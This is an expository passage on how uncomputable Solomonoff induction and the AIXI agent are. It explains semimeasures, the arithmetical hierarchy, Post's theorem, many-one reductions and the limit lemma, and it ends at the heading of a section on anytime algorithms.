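# Classifying idealized agents by computability: the arithmetical hierarchy, limit computability and reflective oracles

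## Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the question of how uncomputable they are

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a method of predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. It combines the predictions of every program that could have produced the symbols seen so far, giving more weight to shorter programs. AIXI, an agent Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the idea from predicting to acting. It picks the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged over a vast class of possible environments. Both describe ideal learning with unlimited computation, and no computer can run either of them exactly.

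Computability theory, a branch of mathematical logic, classifies uncomputable problems by how far they are from being computable. Placing AIXI on this scale requires a few definitions.

### Programs and the halting problem

A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. At each step the machine reads the symbol under its head, and the table determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. It may halt or run forever. Any ordinary programming language can compute the same things, given unlimited memory, so "program" can replace "Turing machine" nearly everywhere. A universal machine can simulate any other machine, given its description.

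A function on finite objects (whole numbers, fractions, strings of text) is computable if some Turing machine computes it, halting on every input. A set is computable if some program can correctly determine whether any given object is a member. A set is computably enumerable if some program lists all its members and nothing else, even if no program can identify every non-member.

The programs that halt form a computably enumerable set. An algorithm can list them by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, printing any program that halts. Every halting program eventually appears on the list. But if a program has not appeared yet, we cannot tell from the list so far whether it will halt later or run forever.

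No other method can separate the programs that halt from those that run forever either. Suppose a program H always halted and correctly output whether program p halts on input x. We could then write a program D that takes a program p as input and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "yes" and halts if H outputs "no". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H cannot exist. It follows that no program can list all the programs that run forever. If one could, we could run it alongside a program that lists all those that halt, and determine whether any given program halts by waiting to see which list it appears on.

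### Why universal prediction leaks probability

A predictor receives a sequence of bits one at a time and, given the bits so far, outputs a probability for the next one. A natural way to build a good predictor is to mix many candidate probability measures μ₁, μ₂ and so on, where μᵢ(x) is the probability under μᵢ that the sequence begins with the string x. Each μᵢ gets a positive weight w(i), the weights add up to at most 1, and the predictor uses the weighted sum of the measures.

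*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that predicting with the mixture adds little loss compared with predicting with any single candidate. A predictor's loss on each bit is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that bit. The weighted sum at x is at least w(i)·μᵢ(x), because the other terms cannot be negative. So the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the i-th candidate by at most −log₂ w(i). A candidate with weight 1/1024 can beat the mixture by at most 10 bits in total, however long the sequence is.

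A mixture over all computable measures predicts about as well as any program could, but the mixture itself is not computable. Sterkenburg traces the reason to an argument that Hilary Putnam made against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic in 1963. Suppose a program converged to correct predictions on every computable sequence. We could then construct a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the program gives probability at most 1/2. (If we can only approximate the probabilities, a threshold of 0.6 also works.) This sequence is computable because the program is, but the program never converges to correct predictions on it, which contradicts the assumption.

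The diagonal argument that ruled out H also shows why no program can list the candidates. A total computable function returns a value on every input. If a program could list all such functions as f₁, f₂ and so on, then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would be total and computable but would differ from every function on the list. The same argument shows that no program can list the computable measures.

Turing machines are easy to list by writing out every possible table of rules in order, but the list includes machines that hang. Solomonoff's approach, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, keeps them, so its mixture includes programs that may at some point stop printing. Wyeth and Hutter point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that no algorithm can determine which programs give true probability measures. For any program q, one can write a machine that silently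 simulates q and, once q halts, prints zeros forever. Its output probabilities form a measure if and only if q halts, so an algorithm that identified the measures would solve the halting problem.

The objects left in the mixture are semimeasures. A semimeasure ν assigns to each string x a number ν(x), with at most 1 for the empty string, such that

ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1)

and likewise for larger alphabets, with one term for each symbol. A probability measure has equality throughout and gives the empty string exactly 1. Here ν(x) is the probability that the output *begins* with x, and the shortfall is the probability that the output gets as far as x and then stops. Wyeth and Hutter give a simple example: the empty string has value 1, and every string of length n ≥ 1 has value 2^(−n−1). That is a source which, half the time, never prints anything, and otherwise prints fair coin flips. The values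 of 0 and 1 are 1/4 each, so half the probability disappears at the first step and none after that.

One can read the missing probability literally, as a chance that the sequence ends, or as a defect of the predictor, which makes no prediction about part of the future. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for the first reading. The choice matters little for defining prediction, but it affects which actions an agent prefers.

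### Solomonoff's prior M

The machine behind Solomonoff's prior is a monotone Turing machine. Sunehag and Hutter describe it in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) by its tapes: an input tape that it reads in one direction, an output tape that it writes in one direction, and a work tape on which it moves freely. It cannot take back a symbol once printed. Let U be a universal machine of this type and feed it fair coin flips. Then M(x) is the probability that U prints an output starting with x:

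M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the minimal programs p for which the output of U begins with x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and 2^(−|p|) is the chance that the first |p| coin flips spell out p. *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity* calls a program minimal for x if it makes the machine print an output starting with x and no proper prefix of the program does. If the minimal programs for some x were 01 and 1101, M(x) would be 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16.

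The sum has to be restricted to minimal programs because it would otherwise be infinite. If 01 produces x, so do 010 and 011, whose probabilities add up to another 1/4, and the same happens at every greater length. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) prints the formula without this restriction, but the reader has to assume it.

M is implicitly a mixture over monotone machines. For every monotone machine T there is a string q that makes U behave like T on whatever input follows. The coin flips begin with q with probability 2^(−|q|), so M(x) is at least 2^(−|q|) times the probability that T prints something starting with x. This is the inequality from the mixture argument, with 2^(−|q|) as the weight, and it holds for every T. Replacing U with another universal machine therefore changes M(x) by at most a constant factor.

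Solomonoff induction assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to a 1 coming after x. Leike and Hutter cite a result that if a predictor that knows the true computable measure makes E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E + O(√E) errors.

As the previous arguments suggest, M is only a semimeasure and its predictions are uncomputable. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* explains that M is not a measure because some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing more. The predictions are uncomputable because they converge on every computable sequence, and Putnam's construction shows that no program can compute predictions that do this.

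### From prediction to action: AIXI

Unlike a predictor, an agent affects what it sees next through its actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes this interaction as a series of steps. At step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Actions and percepts come from finite sets. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands, the observations camera data, and the reward a number that a human supervisor sends.

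The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy maps each history to the next action, or to probabilities for the next action. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) of a series of percepts given a series of actions, and percepts cannot depend on later actions. An environment may stop producing percepts, just as a program may stop producing output, so for each series of actions ν is in general a semimeasure.

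Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which this changes the best policy. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 half the time, and otherwise the environment ends with no reward. If rewards at step t are weighted by 2^(−t) and everything after the end counts as zero, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3.

An infinite sum of rewards may have no finite value, so rewards must be weighted by a discount function. This function assigns the reward at step t a weight γₜ ≥ 0, and the weights must have a finite sum. The most common choice is geometric discounting, where γₜ is the t-th power of some constant below 1. If the constant is 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99 percent of the remaining weight. An agent with a fixed lifetime m can be described the same way, with weight 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards.

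The agent does not know the true environment, so it needs a counterpart of M. This is the universal mixture ξ, a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable environments, those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below with guesses that never decrease. Every such environment gets a positive weight, and simpler ones get more. Leike notes that one can also obtain ξ by feeding coin flips to a universal machine that reads the agent's actions from a second tape.

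AIXI is the agent that maximizes expected discounted reward under ξ. Write V(h, a) for the most that any policy can expect after history h if its next action is a. Then

V(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [γₜ · r(e) + maxₐ′ V(hae, a′)]

and AIXI takes an action a for which V(h, a) is largest. The sum runs over the possible next percepts e, r(e) is the reward in e, and hae is the history with that turn added. In words: for each action, average over what might come back, assume the best choice on the following turn, average again, and so on without end. Two actions may tie for first place, so "AIXI" stands for any policy that fits the description. Hutter's original definition for an unlimited future treats environments that may end differently, which turns out to affect how uncomputable the agent is.

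Two relatives of AIXI, AINU and AIMU, help separate the sources of difficulty. AINU maximizes expected reward under a given lower semicomputable environment ν, which may be only a semimeasure. AIMU does the same under an environment μ that is a probability measure. Neither has to learn its environment, because the environment is part of the agent's definition. AIXI is a special case of AINU because ξ is a lower semicomputable environment, but not of AIMU, because ξ is not a measure.

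The distinction between AINU and AIMU has consequences for computation. The probabilities that a measure gives to all strings of one length add up to exactly 1, so lower bounds on all the others yield an upper bound on any one of them. A program can therefore approximate each probability to any desired precision. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls such functions "estimable" rather than the more common "computable", which is ambiguous when the values are real numbers. The argument fails for a semimeasure because its probabilities can add up to less than 1 by an unknown amount.

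### Out of reach, but how far?

No program computes AIXI, whichever universal machine is used to define it. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's policy. Then there is a computable environment that runs this program, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as the program would, and gives a reward of 1 forever once the agent acts differently. The mixture ξ assigns this environment some positive weight w. If AIXI follows its policy in this environment, it receives no reward, and its expected reward (as a share of the most it could still collect) eventually falls below w. But acting differently at that point would have an expected value of at least w, so the policy is not optimal, which contradicts the definition of AIXI.

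*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) presses the worry, raised by such results, that an uncomputable prior looks like a poor foundation for artificial intelligence if nobody can use it to infer or decide anything. Defenders of such priors reply that algorithms can approximate the ideal. Whether this reply holds depends on the degree of uncomputability. For some uncomputable objects, a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, though it cannot signal when they have converged. For others, no program can do even that without an oracle, an outside source that answers questions no program can. Leike and Hutter require any ideal of a perfect agent to meet this standard of convergence, and hold that one that fails would be useless as a guide to practical research. Their requirement is a stipulation, and it is lenient because it sets no limit on how long the guesses may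 take to converge.

Applying the test requires a scale for sets of numbers (the arithmetical hierarchy), an account of guesses that eventually settle (limit computability), and a way to extend both to probabilities and values. The report then classifies M and its variants, followed by AIXI and its relatives, with proofs that no lower placement is correct. Later sections cover agents that use reflective oracles to reason about agents like themselves, learning problems classified on the same scale, what a placement means in practice, and books that teach the theory.

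## Classifying a set by counting quantifiers

The arithmetical hierarchy, which Stephen Kleene introduced in 1943, sorts sets of natural numbers by the logical form of their definitions. A set's level depends on how many times its definition must alternate between the quantifiers "there is" and "for all". The halting problem needs a single "there is", while questions about what a program does on all its inputs usually need more quantifiers.

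### Numbers, relations and quantifiers

Programs, strings and histories are finite pieces of text, so we can number them. We fix a list of all programs and call the e-th one "program e". Simpson (2009), in *Computability, Unsolvability, Randomness*, encodes a pair of numbers (e, x) as the single number 3^e · 5^x, from which a program can recover e and x by factoring. We can then represent the question "does program e halt on input x?" as the set of numbers encoding the pairs for which the answer is yes.

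Definitions in the hierarchy start from computable relations, which are statements that a program can check for any given numbers. The most useful one here is

H(e, x, s): program e halts on input x within s steps.

The relation H, which holds when program e halts within s steps, is computable because we can run e for s steps and check, even though halting itself is not computable. Longer statements put quantifiers in front of a relation. ∃s means "there is a natural number s such that", and ∀x means "for every natural number x".

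A set B is Σn if there is a computable relation R such that

x ∈ B ⇔ ∃y₁ ∀y₂ ∃y₃ … R(x, y₁, …, yₙ)

with n quantifiers that alternate and start with ∃. It is Πn if it has a definition of the same kind that starts with ∀. It is Δn if it is both Σn and Πn, which usually takes two different formulas. Many authors write Σ⁰n, where the 0 indicates that the quantifiers range over numbers and not over functions.

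The Σ1 sets are exactly the computably enumerable ones. If x ∈ B ⇔ ∃y R(x, y), a program can go through all pairs (x, y) and print x whenever R(x, y) holds. For the other direction, Mayr (2025), in *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, uses a relation like H. If some program halts on exactly the members of B, then x is in B if and only if that program halts on x within some number of steps.

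Negating a formula turns every ∃ into ∀ and every ∀ into ∃, because "there is no y with R" means "for every y, not R". So the complement of a Σn set is Πn. The Δ1 sets are the computable ones, because a program can list both the members and the non-members of such a set until x appears in one of the lists.

We can add a quantifier over a variable that does not appear in the rest of the formula. Every Σn set and every Πn set is therefore both Σn+1 and Πn+1, which means it is Δn+1.

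### Finding a level

*Recursion Theory* (Hofstra, 2007) describes the standard procedure, the Tarski–Kuratowski algorithm. One first writes membership in the set as a formula built from computable relations, quantifiers and the words "and", "or", "not" and "implies". One then moves all the quantifiers to the front and counts the blocks of like quantifiers. If there are n blocks, the set is Σn when the first block is ∃ and Πn when it is ∀. Hofstra notes that, despite the name, the first step is not algorithmic. Finding a good formula takes insight, and some sets have no such formula.

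Before moving quantifiers, rename the variables so that no two quantifiers share one. A quantifier inside one half of an "and" or an "or" can then move out in front unchanged. A quantifier that moves out past a "not" flips, and so does one that leaves the left side of an "implies", because "A implies B" means "not A, or B". For example, if C does not mention s, then

(∃s H(e, x, s)) → C  becomes  ∀s (H(e, x, s) → C).

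Neighbouring quantifiers of the same type can be merged because one number can code a pair. For example, ∃y ∃z R(y, z) can be written with a single quantifier ∃w, where w codes both y and z. The *Chapter 7 Supplemental Notes* (2011) instead replace ∀n ∀s with ∀x followed by "for all n and s below x", which leaves only finitely many cases to check for each x.

A quantifier with a limit, such as "for every z < y", also does not add to the count. If it stands directly before a computable relation, the result is still computable, since a program can check all the cases. If an ∃ stands between them, we can move the ∃ to the front. The formula (∀z < y) ∃u R(z, u) requires a suitable u for each of z = 0, …, y − 1. We can code the list of these values as one number v. The formula then becomes ∃v (∀z < y) R(z, v_z), where v_z is the z-th entry, and a program can check everything after ∃v. The swap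 fails for an unlimited ∀z because the list would be infinite, and a single number cannot code an arbitrary infinite list.

When several quantifiers could move out next, we can choose the order, and our choice can change the result. Hofstra's example is the set of programs that halt on every input and whose outputs all stay below some bound. The first condition has the form ∀∃ and the second has the form ∃∀. Moving the ∃ of the second condition out first gives ∃∀∃, so the set is Σ3. Moving the quantifiers of the first condition out first gives ∀∃∀, so the set is also Π3. The set is therefore Δ3, which a single run of the procedure cannot show.

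### Four sets of programs

The pairs (e, x) for which program e halts on input x have the definition

∃s H(e, x, s)

which is already in the right form. The set is Σ1.

For the programs that halt on every input, the number of steps may depend on the input, so ∃s has to come after ∀x:

∀x ∃s H(e, x, s).

This set, which textbooks call Tot, is Π2.

A program halts on only finitely many inputs if there is some N beyond which it never halts. The definition and its rearrangement are

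∃N ∀x (x > N → ¬∃s H(e, x, s))
⇔ ∃N ∀x ∀s (x ≤ N or ¬H(e, x, s)).

The "not" (¬) turned ∃s into ∀s, which merges with ∀x. Two blocks of quantifiers remain, so this set, Fin, is Σ2. Its complement, the set of programs that halt on infinitely many inputs, is Π2.

A program halts on all but finitely many inputs if there is some N beyond which it always halts:

∃N ∀x (x ≤ N or ∃s H(e, x, s))
⇔ ∃N ∀x ∃s (x ≤ N or H(e, x, s)).

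This time there is no "not" to turn ∃s into ∀s, so ∃s cannot merge with ∀x and forms a third block, which makes the set, Cof, Σ3. Checking "never halts beyond N" takes one search for a counterexample, while checking "always halts beyond N" takes a separate search for every input.

### Oracle machines and the jump

An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can check, in one step, whether a number it has written down is in a fixed set A, called its oracle. A set B is computable from A if some machine with oracle A decides membership in B, halting on every input. The oracle adds computing power only when A is not computable, and even then each run that halts makes only finitely many queries. Hofstra points out that a machine with access to a function f can look up f(x) for one x at a time, but cannot look up whether f takes infinitely many values.

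The jump of a set A, written A′, is the halting problem for programs with oracle A. It is the set of numbers e such that program e, using oracle A, halts on input e. The jump of the empty set, ∅′, is the halting problem for ordinary programs, since an oracle for the empty set always answers "no".

The set of programs that halt on their own number is the halting oracle 0′ in a slightly different coding. To find out whether program e halts on input x, we can write a program that ignores its own input and runs e on x, then check whether the new program halts on its own number.

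The diagonal argument that proved the halting problem uncomputable also works with oracles, so A′ is never computable from A. For example, a halting oracle decides the halting problem for ordinary programs, but not for programs that use the oracle. Repeating the jump n times from the empty set gives ∅⁽ⁿ⁾, and each of these sets is harder to compute than the one before it.

### Post's theorem

Emil Post connected the two scales, alternating quantifiers and repeated jumps. His theorem has two forms, for every n ≥ 0:

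- A set is Σn+1 if and only if a machine with oracle ∅⁽ⁿ⁾ can list its members.
- A set is Δn+1 if and only if it is computable from ∅⁽ⁿ⁾.

For n = 0, these are the facts about Σ1 and Δ1 above. The step from Σ1 to Σ2 shows why the theorem holds in general.

Suppose B is Σ2, so that x ∈ B ⇔ ∃y ∀z R(x, y, z). For each x and y, there is a program that tries z = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and halts if R(x, y, z) fails. It runs forever exactly when ∀z R(x, y, z) is true, so a machine with the halting oracle can decide this with one query. The machine can then list B by going through all pairs (x, y) and printing x whenever the program for that pair runs forever.

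For the other direction, suppose a machine P with the halting oracle lists B. If P prints x, it does so after finitely many steps and finitely many questions. We can write a record of these steps as a single number r, which codes how many steps P took, which programs the oracle classed as halting and which it classed as running forever. Then x is in B if and only if some record r meets three conditions:

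- P prints x within the recorded number of steps when it receives the recorded answers.
- Every program on the "halts" list really halts.
- Every program on the "runs forever" list really runs forever.

A program can check the first condition by simulating P and taking the answers from r. The second has the form ∃t (all of these programs halt within t steps). The third has the form ∀u (none of these programs halts within u steps). With the quantifiers in front, the definition of B begins ∃r ∃t ∀u, and the two existential quantifiers merge into one, leaving ∃∀, so B is Σ2.

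The second form follows from the first. If B is Δ2, a machine with the halting oracle can list both B and its complement, so it can decide membership in B just as a program does for a Δ1 set. Conversely, a machine that decides B with this oracle can list both sets, so both are Σ2. *The Arithmetical Hierarchy* (Soare, 2016) proves the theorem for all n by induction, using the same kind of record.

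The programs that halt on exactly one input form a Δ2 set. To decide whether a program belongs to it, we can ask a halting oracle whether a search for an input on which the program halts ever succeeds, and whether a search for two such inputs does. Equivalently, and without an oracle, a set is Δ2 if some program can make repeated guesses about whether any given item belongs to the set and eventually settle on the right answer.

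Post's theorem describes each level by what a machine with a suitable oracle can list. For a Πn set, the machine can list the non-members. In the table, 0″ is the jump of the halting oracle.

| Level | Oracle | What a machine can do | Example: programs that halt on … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | none | list the members | a given input |
| Δ2 | 0′ | decide membership | exactly one input |
| Σ2 | 0′ | list the members | finitely many inputs |
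| Δ3 | 0″ | decide membership | every input, with outputs below some bound |
| Σ3 | 0″ | list the members | all but finitely many inputs |

### Why a formula gives only an upper bound

The Σ1 formula ∃k (k + k = n) defines the even numbers, but this set is computable, because k never needs to exceed n. A formula gives only an upper bound on a set's level, and another formula might place the set lower. To rule this out, we need to compare the set with others whose difficulty we know.

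A many-one reduction from A to B is a computable function f such that x ∈ A ⇔ f(x) ∈ B. To decide whether x ∈ A, we compute f(x), ask whether f(x) ∈ B and use the answer unchanged. This is stricter than computing A from B, which allows many questions about B and lets the machine reverse the answers.

Reduction is defined this strictly so that it preserves levels of the hierarchy. If B has a Σn definition, replacing x with f(x) in it gives a Σn definition of A, so any set that reduces to a Σn set is itself Σn. The same holds for Πn. Computing one set from another does not always preserve levels. For example, the set of pairs (e, x) for which program e does *not* halt is computable from the halting problem by reversing the answer, but it is not Σ1, because no program can list its members.

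A set is Σn-hard if every Σn set reduces to it, and Σn-complete if it is also Σn itself. Πn-hard and Πn-complete are defined the same way. Soare gives the example of the programs whose halting inputs form a set from which one can compute the halting problem. The collection of these programs is Π3-hard but not Π3-complete, because it is Σ4-complete and therefore at a higher level.

The set ∅⁽ⁿ⁾ is Σn-complete for every n ≥ 1. By Post's theorem, each Σn set B has a machine with oracle ∅⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ that halts on exactly the members of B. For each x, we can construct an oracle program that ignores its input and runs this machine on x. The number of that program is in ∅⁽ⁿ⁾ exactly when x is in B. The reduction needs no oracle because it constructs the program without running it.

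No Σn-complete set is Πn. If one were, every Σn set would be Πn too, including ∅⁽ⁿ⁾. Then ∅⁽ⁿ⁾ would be Δn and so computable from ∅⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, which the diagonal argument rules out. This also shows that each level of the hierarchy contains sets that no lower level does.

All four placements above are the best possible. The set of pairs (e, x) for which program e halts on x is Σ1-complete, by the argument for ∅′. Simpson notes that the problem of whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution is also Σ1-complete, although its definition does not involve programs.

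One construction shows that the second and third examples are complete. Let A be any Π2 set, with x ∈ A ⇔ ∀y ∃z R(x, y, z). Given x, we can write a program that, on input w, searches for a suitable z for each of y = 0, …, w and halts once it has found them all. If x is in A, every search succeeds and the program halts on every input. If x is not in A, some y has no suitable z, and the program runs forever on every input from that y upwards, so it halts on only finitely many inputs. Therefore A reduces to Tot, which makes Tot Π2-complete, and the complement of A reduces to Fin, which makes Fin Σ2-complete.

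Soare's proof that Cof is Σ3-complete builds on this one. If A is Σ3, the previous construction yields programs g(x, y) such that x is in A if and only if, for some y, g(x, y) halts on infinitely many inputs. For each x, we list a set C in stages, with markers 0, 1, 2 and so on placed in order on the numbers not yet in C. Whenever we find a new input on which g(x, y) halts, we put the number under marker y into C and move marker y and every later marker up to the next number not in C.

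If, for some y, g(x, y) halts on infinitely many inputs, then marker y never stops moving, and at most y numbers stay outside C. If there is no such y, every marker eventually stops on a number that never enters C, so infinitely many numbers stay outside. A program that halts on exactly the members of C is therefore in Cof if and only if x is in A.

Completeness is sufficient but not necessary to show that a Σn set is not Δn. Simpson points out that for every n ≥ 1, some Σn sets are neither Δn nor Σn-complete.

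### Common misreadings

"B is Σ2" gives only an upper bound on B's complexity, since every computable set is also Σ2. The claim that B is at least as hard as other Σ2 sets needs the word "hard" or a separate proof. Leike and Hutter therefore pair most of their upper bounds for AIXI and related agents with a level for which the agent is hard, and there is often a gap between the two.

Δn is the intersection of Σn and Πn, not their union, and it is smaller than either class. Fin, for example, is Σ2 but not Δ2, so no program can decide membership in it even with the halting oracle. A policy that is Σn or Πn, however, is always Δn. Leike and Hutter represent a policy π as the set of pairs (h, a) for which π takes action a after history h. If a Σn formula defines this set, then so does a Πn formula, because π takes exactly one action after each history, which makes "π takes a" equivalent to "π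 takes none of the other actions". There are only finitely many other actions, so the second statement can be written as a Πn formula. The same argument works if we start from a Πn formula.

The hierarchy classifies sets of numbers, so a classification of other objects depends on how we code them as numbers. The coding must be computable. If we gave even numbers to the programs that halt and odd numbers to the rest, we could easily tell from a program's number whether it halts, but no algorithm could compute every program's number from its text.

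A policy is an infinite object because it covers infinitely many histories. No single number can code an arbitrary policy, so "there is a policy such that" does not count as a number quantifier. We have to rephrase a definition that uses this phrase in terms of finite objects before we count its quantifiers.

A single yes-or-no question is always computable in the technical sense, because either the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. Leike and Hutter face a similar problem when AIXI's lifetime is fixed. Only finitely many histories matter, so a finite table contains the whole optimal policy, and some program prints that table. To get a meaningful classification, they treat the lifetime as an input and ask how hard it is to find the optimal policy for any given lifetime.

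## Limit computability and answers revised finitely often

A machine with a halting oracle can decide any Δ2 set. An ordinary program can also settle on the right answer about whether a number is in the set, if it may revise its guess finitely many times.

Let g(x, s) be a computable function whose value is always 0 or 1. We read g(x, s) as the guess at stage s about whether x belongs to a set B, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The set B is limit computable if there is such a g for which, for each x, the guesses g(x, 0), g(x, 1), g(x, 2), ... change only finitely often and settle on the right answer. Computability theorists call each change of guess a mind change. The last mind change may come at a different stage for each x, and g doesn't signal that it is the last.

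The halting problem is limit computable. With H(e, x, s) again meaning that program e halts on input x within s steps, let

g((e, x), s) = 1 if H(e, x, s), and 0 otherwise.

The guess is "no" until the program halts and "yes" from then on, so it changes at most once, and only a "yes" is certain to be final.

To guess whether program e halts on exactly one input, we can run it on the inputs 0, …, s for s steps each and guess "yes" if exactly one of these runs has halted. As s grows, the guess can change at most twice, from "no" to "yes" when the first run halts and back to "no" when a second one does.

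### The limit lemma

The limit lemma, which Joseph Shoenfield published in 1959, states that three conditions on a set B are equivalent:

- B is limit computable.
- B is Δ2.
- B is computable from a halting oracle.

Post's theorem covers the last two conditions, so two steps remain.

**Limit computable sets are Δ2.** Suppose the guesses g(x, s) settle on the right answer for every x. Then

x ∈ B ⇔ ∃t ∀s (s ≥ t → g(x, s) = 1)
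⇔ ∀t ∃s (s ≥ t and g(x, s) = 1).

The first formula means that the guess is "yes" at every stage from some point on. The second means that "yes" occurs at arbitrarily late stages. Guesses that alternate forever would also satisfy the second formula, but these guesses settle, so if "yes" keeps occurring, they must settle on "yes". The first formula is Σ2 and the second is Π2, so B is Δ2. Terwijn (2002) uses the same pair of formulas in *Learning and Computing in the Limit* to prove a more general version of the lemma.

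**Sets computable from a halting oracle are limit computable.** Suppose a machine P with a halting oracle decides B. To compute g(x, s), we run P on x for s steps without the oracle. Whenever P queries the oracle about whether a program halts, we run that program for s steps and answer "yes" if it halts in that time and "no" otherwise. Our guess is P's output if P finishes within s steps, and "no" if it doesn't.

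At early stages some of our answers may be wrong, and a wrong answer can lead P to make queries that it would never make with the real oracle. The guesses still settle, because the run of P on x with the real oracle takes finitely many steps and makes queries about finitely many programs. Let t be at least as large as the number of steps in this run and the halting time of every queried program that halts. At any stage s ≥ t, P starts as in the real run, so its first query is the same, and we answer it correctly. P then continues as in the real run up to its second query, which we also answer correctly, and so on until it outputs the right answer.

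Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, proves directly from the formulas that Δ2 sets are limit computable. If B is Δ2, there are computable relations R₁ and R₂ such that

x ∈ B ⇔ ∃a ∀b R₁(x, a, b)
x ∉ B ⇔ ∃a ∀b R₂(x, a, b).

A number a is evidence for "yes" if R₁(x, a, b) holds for every b, and evidence for "no" if R₂(x, a, b) holds for every b. A single b for which the relation fails refutes a as evidence for that answer. In a slightly simplified version of Putnam's construction, at stage s we check every b < s and find the smallest a that is still unrefuted for at least one answer. We guess that answer, or "yes" if a is unrefuted for both. Only the right answer has evidence. Let a be the smallest number that is evidence for it. Eventually, counterexamples refute every smaller number for both answers and refute a for the wrong answer.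 From then on, the guess is right.

### Gold's and Putnam's definitions

Putnam's paper appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* as E. Mark Gold's *Limiting recursion* (1965). According to Terwijn, Gold was apparently unaware of Shoenfield's work. In Gold's definition, an algorithm solves a class of problems in the limit if, for each problem in the class, it generates an infinite sequence of guesses that from some point on are all correct and all the same. If the guesses didn't have to be the same, they could switch forever between the correct answers to a problem that has several. Gold calls the functions and sets that such algorithms decide "limiting recursive". He also considers how to identify an unknown object in the limit, which became a model of learning from a stream of data.

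Putnam relaxes the ordinary notion of a decision procedure in two ways. The machine may change its answer any finite number of times, and we need not be able to tell whether it has finished. It prints a finite list of "yes" and "no" answers, and the last one must be correct. Requiring an infinite list that eventually stops changing gives the same sets, because a machine can make a finite list infinite by repeating its latest answer at every stage, and can make such an infinite list finite by printing an answer only when it differs from the one before. Putnam uses the term "trial and error predicates" for the properties of numbers that such machines decide, and describes them as decidable by "empirical" means. Someone who always assumes that the latest answer is correct will make only finitely many mistakes, but will never be sure of having made the last one.

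### Counting mind changes

Putnam also considered the sets that can be decided with at most k mind changes, where k is the same for every input. He proved that these are exactly the sets that can be built from finitely many computably enumerable sets by union, intersection and complement.

Suppose the guesses about B change at most k times. We can assume that they start with "no", since putting a "no" at the beginning adds at most one change. Let Cᵢ be the set of inputs on which the guess changes at least i times. Each Cᵢ is computably enumerable, because a program can run the guesses and wait for the i-th change. The final guess is "yes" exactly when the number of changes is odd, so B consists of the inputs in C₁ but not C₂, in C₃ but not C₄, and so on up to the bound.

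For the other direction, suppose B is built from m computably enumerable sets. At stage s, we list each of these sets for s steps and guess whether x is in B by treating the lists as complete. The guess can change only when x first appears on one of the lists, which happens at most m times.

Some limit computable sets have no fixed bound k on the number of times the guess changes. One example is the set of finite lists of programs (here, programs without input) of which an odd number halt. We can guess by counting how many programs on the list have halted so far, and this guess changes at most once for each program. Suppose another method never needed more than k changes, whatever the length of the list. A program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text, so we can write k + 1 programs that each apply this method to the list of all k + 1 of them. The first program halts when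 the method guesses "even", the second when it next guesses "odd", the third when it next guesses "even", and so on. Each of these guesses must eventually occur, because otherwise no more programs would halt and the method would never reach the right answer. Each halt makes the current guess wrong, so the method needs k + 1 changes, which contradicts the assumption.

| How often the guess changes | Sets | Example |
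|---|---|---|
| never | computable | even numbers |
| at most once, starting with "no" | Σ1 | programs that halt on a given input |
| at most once, starting with "yes" | Π1 | programs that run forever on a given input |
| at most k times, for a fixed k | combinations of Σ1 sets | programs that halt on exactly one input |
| finitely often for each input | Δ2 | lists of programs of which an odd number halt |

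### The modulus of convergence

A modulus of convergence for g is a function m such that g(x, s) is the right answer for every s ≥ m(x). For the halting problem, we can take m(e, x) to be the number of steps that program e takes to halt on x, or 0 if it never halts.

If g has a computable modulus m, then B is computable, because we can decide whether x is in B by computing m(x) and outputting g(x, m(x)). So no program can compute a modulus for the halting problem, or even an upper bound on one, since any upper bound is also a modulus. The guesses about whether a given program halts change at most once, so even a limit of one mind change does not guarantee a computable modulus.

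We can use a halting oracle to compute a modulus for any g. For t = 0, 1, 2, ..., we ask the oracle whether a search for a change after stage t would ever succeed, and we stop at the first "no".

A set can be computable even if the guesses for it have no computable modulus, because the guesses may be badly chosen. For example, let g(x, s) be 1 if program x halts on its own number at exactly step s, and 0 otherwise. These guesses always settle on 0, so the set they define is empty and computable. But a computable modulus for them would bound the halting times and so solve the halting problem.

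*On the arithmetical complexity of models* recounts how logicians showed that every satisfiable sentence of first-order logic is true of the natural numbers if we interpret its predicates as suitable Δ2 relations, but not always if the relations have to be computable. Putnam used the modulus to prove that, for sentences without the identity sign, relations with a bounded number of mind changes are enough. He replaces each number i other than 0 with a code for the pair (b, i), where b is the first stage after which the guesses about numbers up to i no longer change. Every number that is not such a code represents 0. A program can read b from the code and assume that it is correct until a later change refutes it. For a relation between n numbers, this happens at most n times.

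### Anytime algorithms

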